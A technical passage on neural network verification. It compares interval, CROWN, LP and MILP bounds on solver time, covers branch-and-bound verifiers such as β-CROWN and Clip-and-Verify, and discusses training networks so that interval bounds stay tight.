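Robustness checks need new bounds for each image, so tighter bounds save time only if they shorten that image's solve by more than the extra time they take to compute. Sosnin and Tsay studied a problem where many queries can share the same bounds. They trained networks to imitate a model predictive controller for a system with four state variables. Such a controller chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the system's predicted future. Each query computes how far the state can move in a given direction after four time steps, from any starting point in a given set. Enclosing all the reachable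 states requires one query per direction, but the neuron bounds are the same for every query.

Sosnin and Tsay trained 100 networks with six layers of 10 neurons and 100 with one layer of 60. Each MILP contains one copy of the network per time step, so both versions have 240 ReLUs, but the six-layer version has 24 hidden layers in sequence and the one-layer version has 4. They ran Gurobi 10 with up to 32 threads and a one-hour time limit on a server with AMD EPYC 7742 processors. All times are in seconds.

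| Bounds | Six layers: build | Six layers: solve | Six layers: solved of 100 | One layer: build | One layer: solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996.27 | 76 | 0.03 | 62.57 |
| CROWN | 1.35 | 933.41 | 73 | 0.53 | 75.81 |
| α-CROWN | 65.20 | 571.76 | 82 | 4.01 | 49.68 |
| LP with triangles | 9.36 | 423.15 | 86 | 3.57 | 43.62 |
| LP with two groups of inputs | 38.08 | 344.89 | 86 | 16.16 | 32.64 |
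| LP with four groups of inputs | 85.23 | 271.53 | 96 | 36.39 | 29.60 |
| MILP, one layer at a time | 1.65 | 809.08 | 76 | 0.52 | 65.01 |
| MILP, all earlier layers | 1,125.94 | 5.72 | 100 | 431.36 | 7.80 |

All the methods solved all 100 problems for the one-layer networks.

For the six-layer networks, n queries take 1,125.94 + 5.72n seconds with exact bounds and 0.03 + 996.27n seconds with interval bounds. The two totals are equal when

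n = (1,125.94 − 0.03) / (996.27 − 5.72) ≈ 1.14

so exact bounds are faster from the second query onwards. Against the LP that divides each neuron's inputs into four groups (the partitioned encoding with P = 4), the calculation is

n = (1,125.94 − 85.23) / (271.53 − 5.72) ≈ 3.92

so exact bounds win from the fourth query onwards. The partitioned LP beats interval bounds from the first query, with a total of 357 seconds against 996.

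For the one-layer networks, exact bounds need 8 queries to overtake interval bounds and 19 to overtake the partitioned LP. The totals, in seconds, develop as follows:

| Queries | Six layers: interval | Six layers: LP, P = 4 | Six layers: exact | One layer: interval | One layer: LP, P = 4 | One layer: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 996 | 357 | 1,132 | 63 | 66 | 439 |
| 2 | 1,993 | 628 | 1,137 | 125 | 96 | 447 |
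| 4 | 3,985 | 1,171 | 1,149 | 250 | 155 | 463 |
| 8 | 7,970 | 2,257 | 1,172 | 501 | 273 | 494 |
| 20 | 19,925 | 5,516 | 1,240 | 1,251 | 628 | 587 |

The calculation is probably biased towards interval bounds on the six-layer networks, because the average solve times cover only the problems that every method solved. Interval bounds left 24 of the 100 problems unsolved after an hour. If each of those counts as 3,600 seconds and the other 76 took 996 seconds on average, the mean rises to about 1,620 seconds. Exact bounds would then probably save time overall on the first query. This estimate is rough because the 5.72-second average for exact bounds also leaves out the harder problems.

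Exact bounds also answer some of the queries directly. They include the smallest and largest value of each state variable, so they give the tightest box around the reachable states. With interval bounds, finding this box would take eight queries, a minimum and a maximum for each of the four variables. If those were as hard as the random directions in the experiment, they would take about 2.2 hours, compared with 19 minutes for the exact bounds. Sosnin and Tsay note that the box may be enough to certify that the controller is safe.

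Interval bounds are competitive on the one-layer networks. For a single query, the fastest method, LPs with triangle relaxations, took 47 seconds in total, and interval bounds took 63. CROWN took 76 seconds, although it reduced the average relaxation gap from 15,089% to 850%. A tighter relaxation usually helps the solver but doesn't guarantee a faster search.

The build time depends on how many copies of the network the problem contains. Sosnin and Tsay also computed the largest difference between each network's action and the original controller's, which requires only one copy. Exact bounds for a six-layer network then took 5.5 seconds instead of 1,126. They reduced the average solve time from 1,238 to 885 seconds, so they saved more time than they took to compute, even for a single query. The reduction in solve time was smaller than in the four-step problem, probably because much of the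 MILP describes the original controller, which bounds on the network don't tighten.

Which tight bounding method is fastest also depends on the network and the hardware. In this comparison, α-CROWN took 65 seconds on the four-step problem with six-layer networks, while LPs took 9 seconds and gave a tighter relaxation. α-CROWN normally benefits from a graphics processor, but these networks are too small for one to help much.

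### Speed-ups that leave out the tightening

Plate and colleagues compared interval and LP-based bounds on 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. Each network approximates one of three standard test functions of two variables, and the task was to minimize the network's output over that function's whole domain. Gurobi 11.0.1 had 300 seconds to solve each problem.

LP tightening reduced the width of the bounds to a geometric mean of 0.54 times the interval width. On the problems that Gurobi solved with both sets of bounds, it reduced the computing time to 0.57 times the original. The number of solved problems rose only from 911 to 912.

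These times probably don't include the tightening, because Plate and colleagues describe them as the time to solve the optimisation problem and don't mention adding the time for the LPs. The 0.57 therefore shows that tighter bounds made the search faster, but not that tightening saved time overall.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* notes that the LPs take considerable time, because there are two for every neuron. A network with ten hidden layers of 50 neurons needs up to 1,000 LPs, which take 10 seconds in total if each takes 10 milliseconds. If tightening saves 43% of the solve time, it saves more time than the LPs take only when a single query with interval bounds would take more than about 23 seconds. If ten queries use the same tightened bounds, that threshold falls to about 2.3 seconds per query.

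LP tightening raised the share of stable neurons by only 5.5 percentage points in this experiment. CROWN raised it by about 44 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, even though CROWN is no tighter than the LPs when both start from the same earlier bounds. The difference may come from the input regions. Plate and colleagues used the whole domain, where many neurons change state, and no bound can make such a neuron stable. Two-thirds of their networks also used clipped ReLUs, which limit each neuron's output and leave less for LPs to tighten.

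The width of the bounds is a poor measure of how much computing time tightening will save. When Plate and colleagues rescaled their ordinary ReLU networks without changing their functions, the interval bounds shrank to 0.39 times their original width, but computing time fell by only 6%. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's bounds and its actual values by the same factor, so the relaxation is no tighter relative to those values. Tightening helps when it brings the bounds closer to the neuron's true range, especially if they no longer include zero.

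Plate and colleagues didn't test MILP-based tightening because they expected it to quickly take more time than it saved. Whether it does depends on the size of the problem. For one copy of Sosnin and Tsay's six-layer controller, MILP bounds took only seconds to compute and saved more time than that on a single query. On the larger problems, they gave a net saving with either 512 threads or several queries to spread the computing time over.

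Badilla and colleagues also left the tightening time out of their verification results, because its importance depends on how many times the user solves the model. They tested ten images on each of four digit classifiers, one per architecture, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.18. Each run used four cores of a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor and 6 GB of memory, with a one-hour limit for each bound and each verification problem.

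The solver solved the most problems to optimality with MILP bounds, followed by LP bounds and then naive bounds. When the test was whether the solver came within 1% of the optimum, LP bounds did best overall and beat MILP bounds on a network with two layers of 800 neurons, but MILP bounds did best on the deepest networks. On the shallower networks, all three kinds of bounds brought the solver within 1%, and naive bounds worked about as well as the others.

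A gap below 1% is usually enough for a verdict, because the verdict depends only on the sign of the optimum. If the proven bound is within 1% of the best value found, the two have the same sign.

Naive bounds give every neuron in a layer the same range, centred on zero, so they are looser than interval bounds and never show that a neuron is stable. Interval bounds should therefore do at least as well on these shallow networks, although Badilla and colleagues didn't test them. Gurobi's presolve may also have tightened the naive bounds towards the interval ones, which would help explain why the naive bounds did so well.

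When approximate bounds are already close to the exact ones, exact bounds can take far longer and barely reduce the number of cases a verifier examines. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) compares the two in a verifier that splits the problem into cases, on 45 problems from a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Exact bounds took 823.3 seconds per problem on average, and approximate bounds took 1.0. The verifier examined 276.98 cases with exact bounds and 277.58 with approximate ones. The approximate bounds were for constrained zonotopes, a more detailed kind of set than a box, so the result doesn't show that interval bounds would have been enough.

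### Conditions under which interval bounds suffice

Interval bounds on the first layer are exact over a box of inputs, so they suffice there, but verification can still be hard. For Tjeng and colleagues' classifier with a single layer of 500 ReLUs, the verifier had exact bounds on every hidden neuron and still ran out of time on many of the images. Better hidden-layer bounds couldn't have helped, but a tighter encoding of each neuron or splitting the input region could have.

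The measured evidence that interval bounds suffice for shallow networks comes from Sosnin and Tsay's one-layer controllers. Interval bounds solved every problem there and were 15 seconds slower than the best method on a single query. For shallow image classifiers, the claim is an inference from Badilla and colleagues' results with naive bounds. None of these experiments establishes the depth at which interval bounds stop being enough. That depth would depend on the weights, and networks trained to have narrow intervals can be much deeper and still work with interval bounds. The interval pass is fast enough that a verifier can run it and count the unstable neurons in each layer instead of judging by depth.

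**Small regions.** The claim that interval bounds suffice for small input regions is also an inference, because none of the experiments varied the size of the region with interval bounds alone. Each layer multiplies the half-widths of the intervals by at most the sum of the absolute weights into a neuron. If that sum is 5 and the inputs may change by 0.001, the half-width is at most 0.005 in the first layer and about 3 in the fifth. A neuron whose pre-activation is 1 at the centre of its interval would be stable in the first layer, but might not be in the fifth. If no pre-activation is zero at the central input, every neuron is stable under interval arithmetic when the region is small enough, but in a deep network that region may be far too small to be useful.

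Tjeng and colleagues' comparison supports the argument indirectly. Bounds for a small region around each image reduced the solve time from 56 seconds to 0.08 seconds, but LPs had tightened the bounds in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much interval arithmetic alone would gain.

Zhao and colleagues measured the advantage of fast methods at short time budgets, but interval arithmetic was only one of the three fast methods. CROWN is the better choice for networks like theirs if it runs on a graphics processor in about the same time as interval arithmetic, as it did in their test.

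For a single query, interval bounds were faster on average than exact bounds in both of Sosnin and Tsay's four-step problems. Bounds from LPs with triangle relaxations were faster than interval bounds in both problems, even counting the time to compute them. Having only one query is therefore a reason to avoid solving MILPs for the bounds of a deep problem, but not necessarily LPs.

A verifier can estimate the build time by solving a few of the LPs, but the solve time is much harder to predict. A sensible approach is to start the search with interval bounds and run it for about as long as the tightening would take. If the search finishes in that time, the verifier avoids the tightening, and if it doesn't, the verifier has lost only about as much time as the tightening takes. For the six-layer controllers, that would mean trying interval bounds for about 9 seconds before turning to LPs.

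## Supplying intermediate bounds to branch-and-bound verifiers

A MILP solver receives one set of bounds and then searches by itself. A verifier with its own branch and bound needs bounds for every case it examines, and it may examine hundreds of thousands. A bounding procedure that takes one second per case would take more than a day for 100,000 cases. For most neurons, these verifiers have therefore always relied on bounds that are fast to compute.

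De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, describe an earlier verifier by Bunel and colleagues called BaBSR, then replace most of its parts. BaBSR handles each case as follows:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on every hidden pre-activation.
2. Replace each stable ReLU with its equation and each unstable one with its triangle relaxation.
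3. Minimise the output over this relaxation with an LP. If the minimum is positive, discard the case.
4. Run the network on the input from the LP's solution, and stop if it is a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split an unstable ReLU into an active and an inactive case, and continue with whichever open case has the lowest bound.

The intermediate bounds from step 1 determine the relaxation and which ReLUs are worth splitting. A ReLU that the bounds show to be stable does not need to be split. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also splits ReLUs, and it fixes a ReLU's state without a split when the bounds determine that state.

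### Cheap bounds for hidden neurons, tight bounds for the output

*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that verifiers often use looser relaxations for intermediate bounds than for the output because each hidden neuron needs two bounds, while the output needs one lower bound per case. In a medium-sized convolutional network, updating the bounds after a split can take thousands of bounding computations.

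BaBSR solves an LP to bound the output, but for the hidden neurons it runs two fast methods and keeps the tighter result. The methods are interval arithmetic and a form of linear bound propagation by Wong and Kolter, which gives the lower bounding line of each unstable ReLU the same slope as the upper one.

De Palma and colleagues tested whether fast bounds were also good enough for the output. They used 100 robustness problems for each of three colour-image classifiers, with a one-hour limit per problem. The verifier timed out on 66%, 84% and 53% of the problems when it used only the better of the output bounds from CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, compared with 25%, 17% and 7% when it used LPs solved with Gurobi.

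Their own solver for the same relaxation, which runs on a graphics processor and stops before it converges, reduced the timeouts to 20%, 10% and 3%. On the smallest network, it examined an average of 166,478 cases per problem, compared with 7,014 for Gurobi, and still finished sooner. Its output bounds were slightly looser, but computing them much faster made up for this. The bounds from plain propagation were too loose.

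### Choosing the ReLU to split

BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the output bound. One of its scores multiplies the height of a neuron's triangle relaxation at zero, |l|u/(|l| + u), by the weight of that neuron's upper line in the output bound. Loose intermediate bounds inflate this height, which can lead BaBSR to split the wrong neurons.

In the small network, both first-layer neurons have bounds [−2, 2] and a height of 1. The neuron h1 + h2 − 2.5 is always inactive, so one of the two cases from splitting it contains no inputs. Its interval of [−2.5, 1.5] still gives it a height of about 0.94, which makes it look almost as promising to split as the first-layer neurons. Lowering its upper bound to CROWN's 0.5 reduces the height to about 0.42.

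De Palma and colleagues use such scores only to shortlist up to two ReLUs per layer. Their method then bounds both cases of each shortlisted split with fast propagation and picks the split whose worse case has the highest bound. On the deepest of the three classifiers, this reduced the average number of cases from 15,443 to 1,702 and the average time from 234 to 32 seconds. Marabou and α,β-CROWN now include lookahead branching, a more general form of this idea.

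### How β-CROWN enforces a split

Splitting a ReLU adds a constraint, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which an LP solver can include directly. Plain linear bound propagation replaces the split ReLU with the linear equation for its branch, but still optimises over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the constraint. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces β-CROWN, which solves this problem. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines it with α-CROWN's adjustable slopes.

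Suppose both first-layer neurons of the small network are inactive and the verifier needs an upper bound on x1 + 1. The maximum over the whole box is 2. But the constraints x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 add up to 2x1 ≤ 0, so the maximum in this case is 1.

β-CROWN gives each constraint a non-negative multiplier. Both sums are at most zero in this case, so subtracting multiples of them can only raise the expression:

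x1 + 1 ≤ x1 + 1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

With β1 = β2 = ½, the right-hand side is 1 for every input, which is the exact bound. Neither constraint gives this bound alone. If β2 is 0, the maximum of the right-hand side over the box is at least 2 for every β1.

In a deep network, β-CROWN adds each multiplier when the backward pass reaches the split neuron's layer. It then improves the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any step. Wang and colleagues report that their verifier was up to three orders of magnitude faster than LP-based branch and bound on a common set of colour-image problems.

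The multipliers also expose cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the verifier adds a third constraint to the example, that a neuron with pre-activation x1 − 0.5 is active. The first two constraints require x1 ≤ 0 and the third requires x1 ≥ 0.5. Interval arithmetic misses this contradiction because each pre-activation can satisfy its own constraint. For any output y, multipliers of β/2, β/2 and β give the lower bound

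y + (β/2)(x1 + x2) + (β/2)(x1 − x2) − β(x1 − 0.5) = y + 0.5β

This grows without limit as β increases, so the verifier eventually gets a positive bound and discards the case. Without such a check, it could fix the state of every ReLU and still be unable to discard an empty case. Wang and colleagues point out that plain bound propagation therefore makes the search incomplete, unless the verifier runs extra checks that take a lot of computation.

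Once branching has fixed the state of every unstable ReLU, no triangle relaxations remain, and β-CROWN can approach the exact minimum for that subproblem. Loose but valid intermediate bounds therefore lengthen the search without making it incomplete.

### Intersecting interval and linear bounds

CROWN's lower bound on h1 + h2 can be looser than the interval bound for some choices of slope, so a verifier can benefit from computing both. De Palma and colleagues use a version of CROWN that gives the lower line a slope of 1 whenever u ≥ −l, so its lower bound here is −2.

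| Method | Range of h1 + h2 | Shows h1 + h2 is active | Shows h1 + h2 − 3.5 is inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 4] | Yes | No |
| Wong and Kolter's method | [−1, 3] | No | Yes |
| CROWN with lower slope 1 | [−2, 3] | No | Yes |
| Interval arithmetic and CROWN together | [0, 3] | Yes | Yes |

Interval arithmetic gives the better lower bound because it cuts off each ReLU's output at zero, whereas a lower line with slope 1 allows the output to be negative wherever the pre-activation is negative. The intersection of the two ranges is tighter than either.

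Interval arithmetic is therefore a useful fallback even for a verifier with better methods, because it guards against poorly chosen slopes with a single pass that takes little compute. α-CROWN could also find the lower bound of 0 by moving the slopes to 0, but it would need several gradient steps.

On this example, BaBSR combines interval arithmetic with Wong and Kolter's method to get [0, 3]. De Palma and colleagues' verifier, BaDNB, replaces interval arithmetic with CROWN and gets the looser bounds [−1, 3]. The newer pair did better on the real networks they tested, but they didn't test all three methods together. Adding interval arithmetic would never have loosened BaDNB's bounds, though it might not have tightened them often enough to matter.

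### Where interval arithmetic saves a backward pass

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's linear bounds. It handles networks made of many kinds of operations, not just chains of layers. Xu and colleagues note that interval bounds also extend easily to such networks but can be very loose.

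When the input region is a box, interval bounds are exact in the first layer, so a backward pass would only repeat them. In later layers, a verifier can run interval arithmetic first, then propagate linear bounds backward only for the neurons that remain unstable. This halves the work for the second layer of the small network, because interval bounds already fix the signs of h1 + h2 and h1 + h2 − 4.5. The saving is smaller when interval bounds fix the signs of few neurons' inputs, as in Zhao and colleagues' digit classifiers.

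A verifier can also use interval bounds for all hidden layers and linear propagation only for the output. This combination is called CROWN-IBP, and auto_LiRPA offers it as a bounding mode. For one output of a network with m layers of n neurons, CROWN-IBP takes time on the order of mn², while using CROWN on every layer takes on the order of m²n³.

Suppose the small network's output is ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2.5), which is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5. CROWN-IBP starts from the interval [−2.5, 1.5] for the pre-activation a and uses the upper line 0.375(a + 2.5). Substituting the linear bound a ≤ x1 − 0.5 gives 0.375(x1 + 2), which is at most 1.125. Full CROWN first tightens the upper bound on a to 0.5, and its output bound is also 0.5. CROWN-IBP therefore recovers some of the precision lost by interval arithmetic, but loose intervals in the hidden layers still weaken its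 final bound.

Intervals also save memory. Xu and colleagues' backward method stores a matrix of coefficients with one row for each neuron it bounds and one column for each neuron in the layer it has reached. A convolutional layer with 32 channels of 32 × 32 values has 32,768 neurons. Carrying all their bounds back to a layer of the same size takes one full matrix for the lower bounds and another for the upper bounds. Each matrix has about 1.07 billion numbers and takes 4.3 GB at four bytes per number. Interval arithmetic stores only two numbers per neuron, or about 0.3 MB for the layer. A verifier can avoid the large matrices by bounding the neurons in smaller groups or by exploiting the structure of convolutions. If neither saves enough memory, using interval bounds for that layer still lets the computation continue.

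### Keeping the root's bounds or recomputing them

A split can tighten the bounds on every later layer. In the small network, for example, the neuron h1 + h2 − 2.5 becomes inactive when x1 + x2 does. A verifier that recomputes the bounds detects this immediately, while one that keeps the bounds from the root problem, before any splits, still treats the neuron as unstable and may split it later.

The root's bounds remain valid in every case because each case covers only part of the original region. De Palma and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same three classifiers, using their own solver for the output. All figures are averages, and each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds.

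| Intermediate bounds | 3,172 ReLUs: time | Cases | 6,244 ReLUs: time | Cases | 6,756 ReLUs, deeper: time | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 526.8 s | 94,959 | 245.7 s | 21,429 | 31.5 s | 1,704 |
| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 384.6 s | 56,824 | 248.2 s | 15,750 | 18.0 s | 490 |
| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, at the root only | 329.5 s | 97,219 | 230.3 s | 43,953 | 11.4 s | 534 |

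Keeping the root's bounds was fastest on all three networks. On the network with 6,244 ReLUs, it nearly tripled the number of cases but cut the time per case from about 16 milliseconds to 5, so the total time fell by only 7%. On the deeper network, the total time fell by 36%.

On the smallest network, the verifier explored nearly as many cases when it recomputed interval and Wong–Kolter bounds after every split as when it computed the tighter CROWN bounds once, at the root. Computing the CROWN bounds once also took less time. On the network with 6,244 ReLUs, updating the bounds after every split halved the number of cases, but the verifier still took slightly longer overall.

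With root-only bounds and its other improvements, BaDNB took 309, 166 and 11 seconds per problem on the three networks, while a MILP solved by Gurobi took 2,582, 1,703 and 1,831 seconds. Gurobi ran on six CPU cores and BaDNB on a GPU, and the MILP used interval and Wong–Kolter bounds without any LP tightening. This setup favours BaDNB, but the MILP's looser bounds alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

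Later verifiers also kept the root's bounds. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), which extends α,β-CROWN's search beyond ReLUs, updates only the bounds of the neurons it splits. β-CROWN can in principle optimise every hidden neuron's bounds under the split constraints, and so get tighter bounds than an LP with fixed intermediate bounds. But Zhou, Chavez and colleagues explain in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) that this takes too much computation in practice, because hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. Existing implementations therefore compute intermediate bounds once, for example with α-CROWN, and optimise only the output bound during the search.

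### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

A verifier can also split the input box. Each part is a box, so interval arithmetic gives exact first-layer bounds for it. A ReLU split instead adds a constraint that generally cuts across the box at an angle, and interval arithmetic can use this constraint only to narrow the split neuron's own range.

In the small network, the true maximum of h1 + h2 is 2, both on the whole square and in every case below.

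| Case | Interval upper bound | CROWN upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 4 | 3 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 4 | 3 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 4 | 2 |
| x2 between −1 and 0 | 3 | 2.67 |
| x2 between 0 and 1 | 3 | 2.67 |

Forcing x1 + x2 to be non-negative doesn't improve the interval bound, because h1 can still reach 2. Even with both ReLUs active, the interval bound stays at 4, although h1 + h2 is now 2x1. No ReLUs are left to split in the first layer, so interval arithmetic alone cannot prove that h1 + h2 is below 2.5. Linear propagation adds the two expressions, cancels x2 and gets the exact bound. A verifier that splits ReLUs can use intervals for the hidden neurons, but it needs linear bounds or an LP for the output.

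Input splitting works with intervals alone. If x2 lies in a range of width w, the interval upper bound on h1 + h2 is 2 + w. Halving the range of x2 twice gives four boxes, each with a bound of 2.5, and a third halving lowers the bound to 2.25. The choice of input matters, because halving the range of x1 instead leaves the bound at 4 in the half where x1 is positive.

The interval error also shrinks with the box in larger networks, so many fast evaluations on small boxes can replace a few slow ones on large boxes. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs: halving every input once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, such as the aircraft networks, and about 10^236 for an image with 784 pixels. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses only ReLU splitting, on the grounds that input splitting is inefficient in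 high dimensions. A ReLU needs at most one split along any path of the search, however many inputs the network has.

Bounds that are quick to compute therefore suit input splitting in low dimensions. The networks are often small enough for the verifier to recompute all the bounds in every box, and each split tightens them from the first layer onwards. Linear bounds still need fewer boxes, as the table suggests, so interval bounds are faster overall only if they save more time on each box than the extra boxes take.

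### Updating bounds without a new backward pass

Zhou and colleagues' method, Clip-and-Verify, updates the hidden bounds during the search without recomputing them in full. Linear bound propagation already produces a linear function of the input for every neuron, and the verifier stores these functions at the root. When the input box shrinks, the verifier finds their new minima and maxima by applying the interval rule to the stored coefficients.

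For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 were unstable, a new propagation could take 10 seconds per case, while evaluating the stored functions took 0.3 seconds. The stored functions still use the root's relaxation, so their results can be looser than those of a full new propagation.

The verifier shrinks the box using constraints it already has. After a ReLU split, it uses the neuron's stored linear bound to turn the required sign into a linear constraint on the input. During input splitting, it uses the output's linear bound to identify the part of the box it has already proved safe.

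Suppose the claim is that h1 + h2 is always below 2.5. CROWN's bound h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 proves this wherever x1 < 0.5, which is three-quarters of the square. Only the strip with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remains. There, both first-layer pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2], and the upper line for each ReLU becomes 0.8a + 0.4. The new bound is

h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This proves the claim without any split. The interval bound on the strip is still 4, so the proof needs linear bounds, but interval arithmetic supplies the new first-layer ranges that the linear bounds use.

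Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because it replaces the remaining region with the smallest box around it whenever a single constraint applies. Their complete clipping applies the constraints directly to each neuron's bound, with multipliers like those in β-CROWN. For one constraint, it finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting at most n candidate values, where n is the number of inputs. For several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test on an aircraft network, this took 0.0028 seconds per call on average, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when it stopped after ten iterations, and the average errors in the bounds were similar.

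Clipping reduced the number of cases on three benchmarks with input splitting, but the version that left the fewest cases wasn't always the fastest. The figures are totals for each benchmark, and the times cover only the problems the verifier proved.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.15 million | 3.12 million, 151 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
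| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.44 million | 2.69 million, 1,194 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

On the last benchmark, complete clipping took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping because it removed few additional cases. It helped more on hard control problems. For one drone model, relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. For a larger version, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit. α,β-CROWN without clipping finished neither model.

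With ReLU splitting, tightening only selected neurons worked better. On a colour-image classifier, applying complete clipping to every neuron cut the average number of cases from 6,109 to 1,882 but nearly doubled the average time, from 4.20 to 8.23 seconds. Tightening only 20 neurons per layer took 4.24 seconds and proved 86 properties, compared with 84 without clipping. On the controller benchmark, by contrast, tightening every neuron was fastest, taking 7.66 seconds in total compared with 13.37 for tightening none.

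These results qualify De Palma and colleagues' argument for keeping the root's bounds, which was based on comparing full recomputation with no updates. Clipping is a third option that takes far less time than recomputation. On a benchmark of larger image classifiers with 100 classes, adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 126 and cut the average number of cases from 1,536 to 153. For a verifier that already propagates linear bounds, a quick update in each case now seems the better default.

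### How these verifiers rank

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a ranking. Eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew during the evaluation.

| Place | Tool | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with input or ReLU splitting, and MILPs for some smaller networks |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | SMT-style search that learns from conflicts |
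| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, with input splitting on small problems and ReLU splitting on larger networks |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes, with input and ReLU splitting together |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets, a more detailed kind of set than a box |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets with several levels of approximation |
| 7 | SobolBox | |

α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2021, entered every benchmark and used Clip-and-Verify for the first time. For its MILPs it takes intermediate bounds from α-CROWN, so tight linear bounds also serve as its big-M constants. The ranking compares whole tools on hardware of equal cost and can't show how much of a tool's success comes from its bounds. It also depends slightly on the scoring, since NNV and nnenum swap places under an alternative scheme.

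Marabou wasn't among the ranked tools in 2025. In earlier competition results that Zhou and colleagues collected, it proved 134 properties on the aircraft networks, compared with 138 for α,β-CROWN, but none on two benchmarks of larger image classifiers.

The ranking may have changed in the 2026 competition. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced broadly similar procedures and scheduled the results presentation for 24–25 July in Lisbon.

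## Training or rewriting a network so that interval bounds are enough

A verifier usually has to take the network as given and tighten the bounds. Whoever trains the network can instead look for weights that already give small big-M constants and many stable neurons under interval arithmetic. The interval bounds are a function of the weights, so gradient descent can tighten them while also reducing the prediction error.

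### Differentiating the interval rule

The interval rule computes a neuron's upper bound U by multiplying each positive weight by its input's upper bound u and each negative weight by its input's lower bound l, then adding the products and the bias. The derivative of U with respect to each weight is therefore the u or l that multiplies it, and the derivative with respect to the bias is 1. U has a kink where a weight crosses zero, but gradient descent already works despite the many kinks in ReLU networks. Standard training software can differentiate the whole interval pass, including the effect of an early weight on the bounds of every later layer.

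The neuron h1 + h2 − 2.5 from the small network has weights w1 = w2 = 1 and bias c = −2.5. Since h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2], its interval upper bound is U = 2w1 + 2w2 + c = 1.5, and the gradient of U with respect to (w1, w2, c) is (2, 2, 1). A gradient descent step of size 0.2 lowers both weights to 0.6 and the bias to −2.7. The new upper bound is 2.4 − 2.7 = −0.3, so interval arithmetic now shows that the neuron is always inactive. It was always inactive before the step too, so the network still computes the same function, but a verifier no longer needs tighter bounds to prove the neuron inactive.

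Most steps do change the function. Training therefore minimises the prediction error plus λ times the penalty, and a larger λ usually makes the network easier to verify but less accurate.

### The ReLU stability loss

The idea of training for stable neurons goes back to Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. The natural penalty is −sign(U)·sign(L), which is −1 for a stable neuron and 1 for an unstable one. This function is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version, added up over the hidden neurons:

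−tanh(1 + U·L)

Making the weights sparse, by adding an L1 penalty (on the weights' absolute values) and removing small weights, already made some intractable verification problems tractable. Adding the stability loss then made exact verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

The smooth version is also nearly flat when the interval is wide. Its slope with respect to the product U·L has a magnitude of about 0.6 for bounds of [−0.5, 0.5] but about 10⁻²⁰ for [−5, 5], so it provides almost no gradient for training on wide intervals.

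*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* tested this loss on networks whose intervals cover a whole input domain. The loss had little effect on accuracy, with test errors between 0.93 and 1.10 times those of networks trained without it, but it also brought little benefit. In the five-layer networks for the hardest two-input function, an average of at least 120 of the 125 neurons stayed unstable, and the solver still ran out of time. Xiao and colleagues worked with small regions around images, where intervals are narrower, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

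### Penalties on width, stability and the relaxation gap

Tsay, the author of that 2026 paper, proposes three other penalties, each aimed at a different part of the MILP.

The **width penalty** is the average over all hidden neurons of U − L, the width of a neuron's interval. An unstable neuron's two big-M constants add up to this width, so a smaller width means a tighter relaxation. The width equals the sum of the neuron's absolute input weights, each multiplied by the width of its input's interval. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on weights that multiply wide intervals, while an L1 penalty applies equally to all weights.

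The **stability penalty** is an average over neurons. Each unstable neuron contributes min(−L, U), its interval's distance from stability, and each stable neuron contributes zero. For h1 + h2 − 2.5 the contribution is min(2.5, 1.5) = 1.5, and reducing it means lowering U, as in the example above. The gradient doesn't shrink when the interval is wide. Reducing the penalty helps even if a neuron stays unstable, because the smaller of −L and U limits the error of its triangle relaxation.

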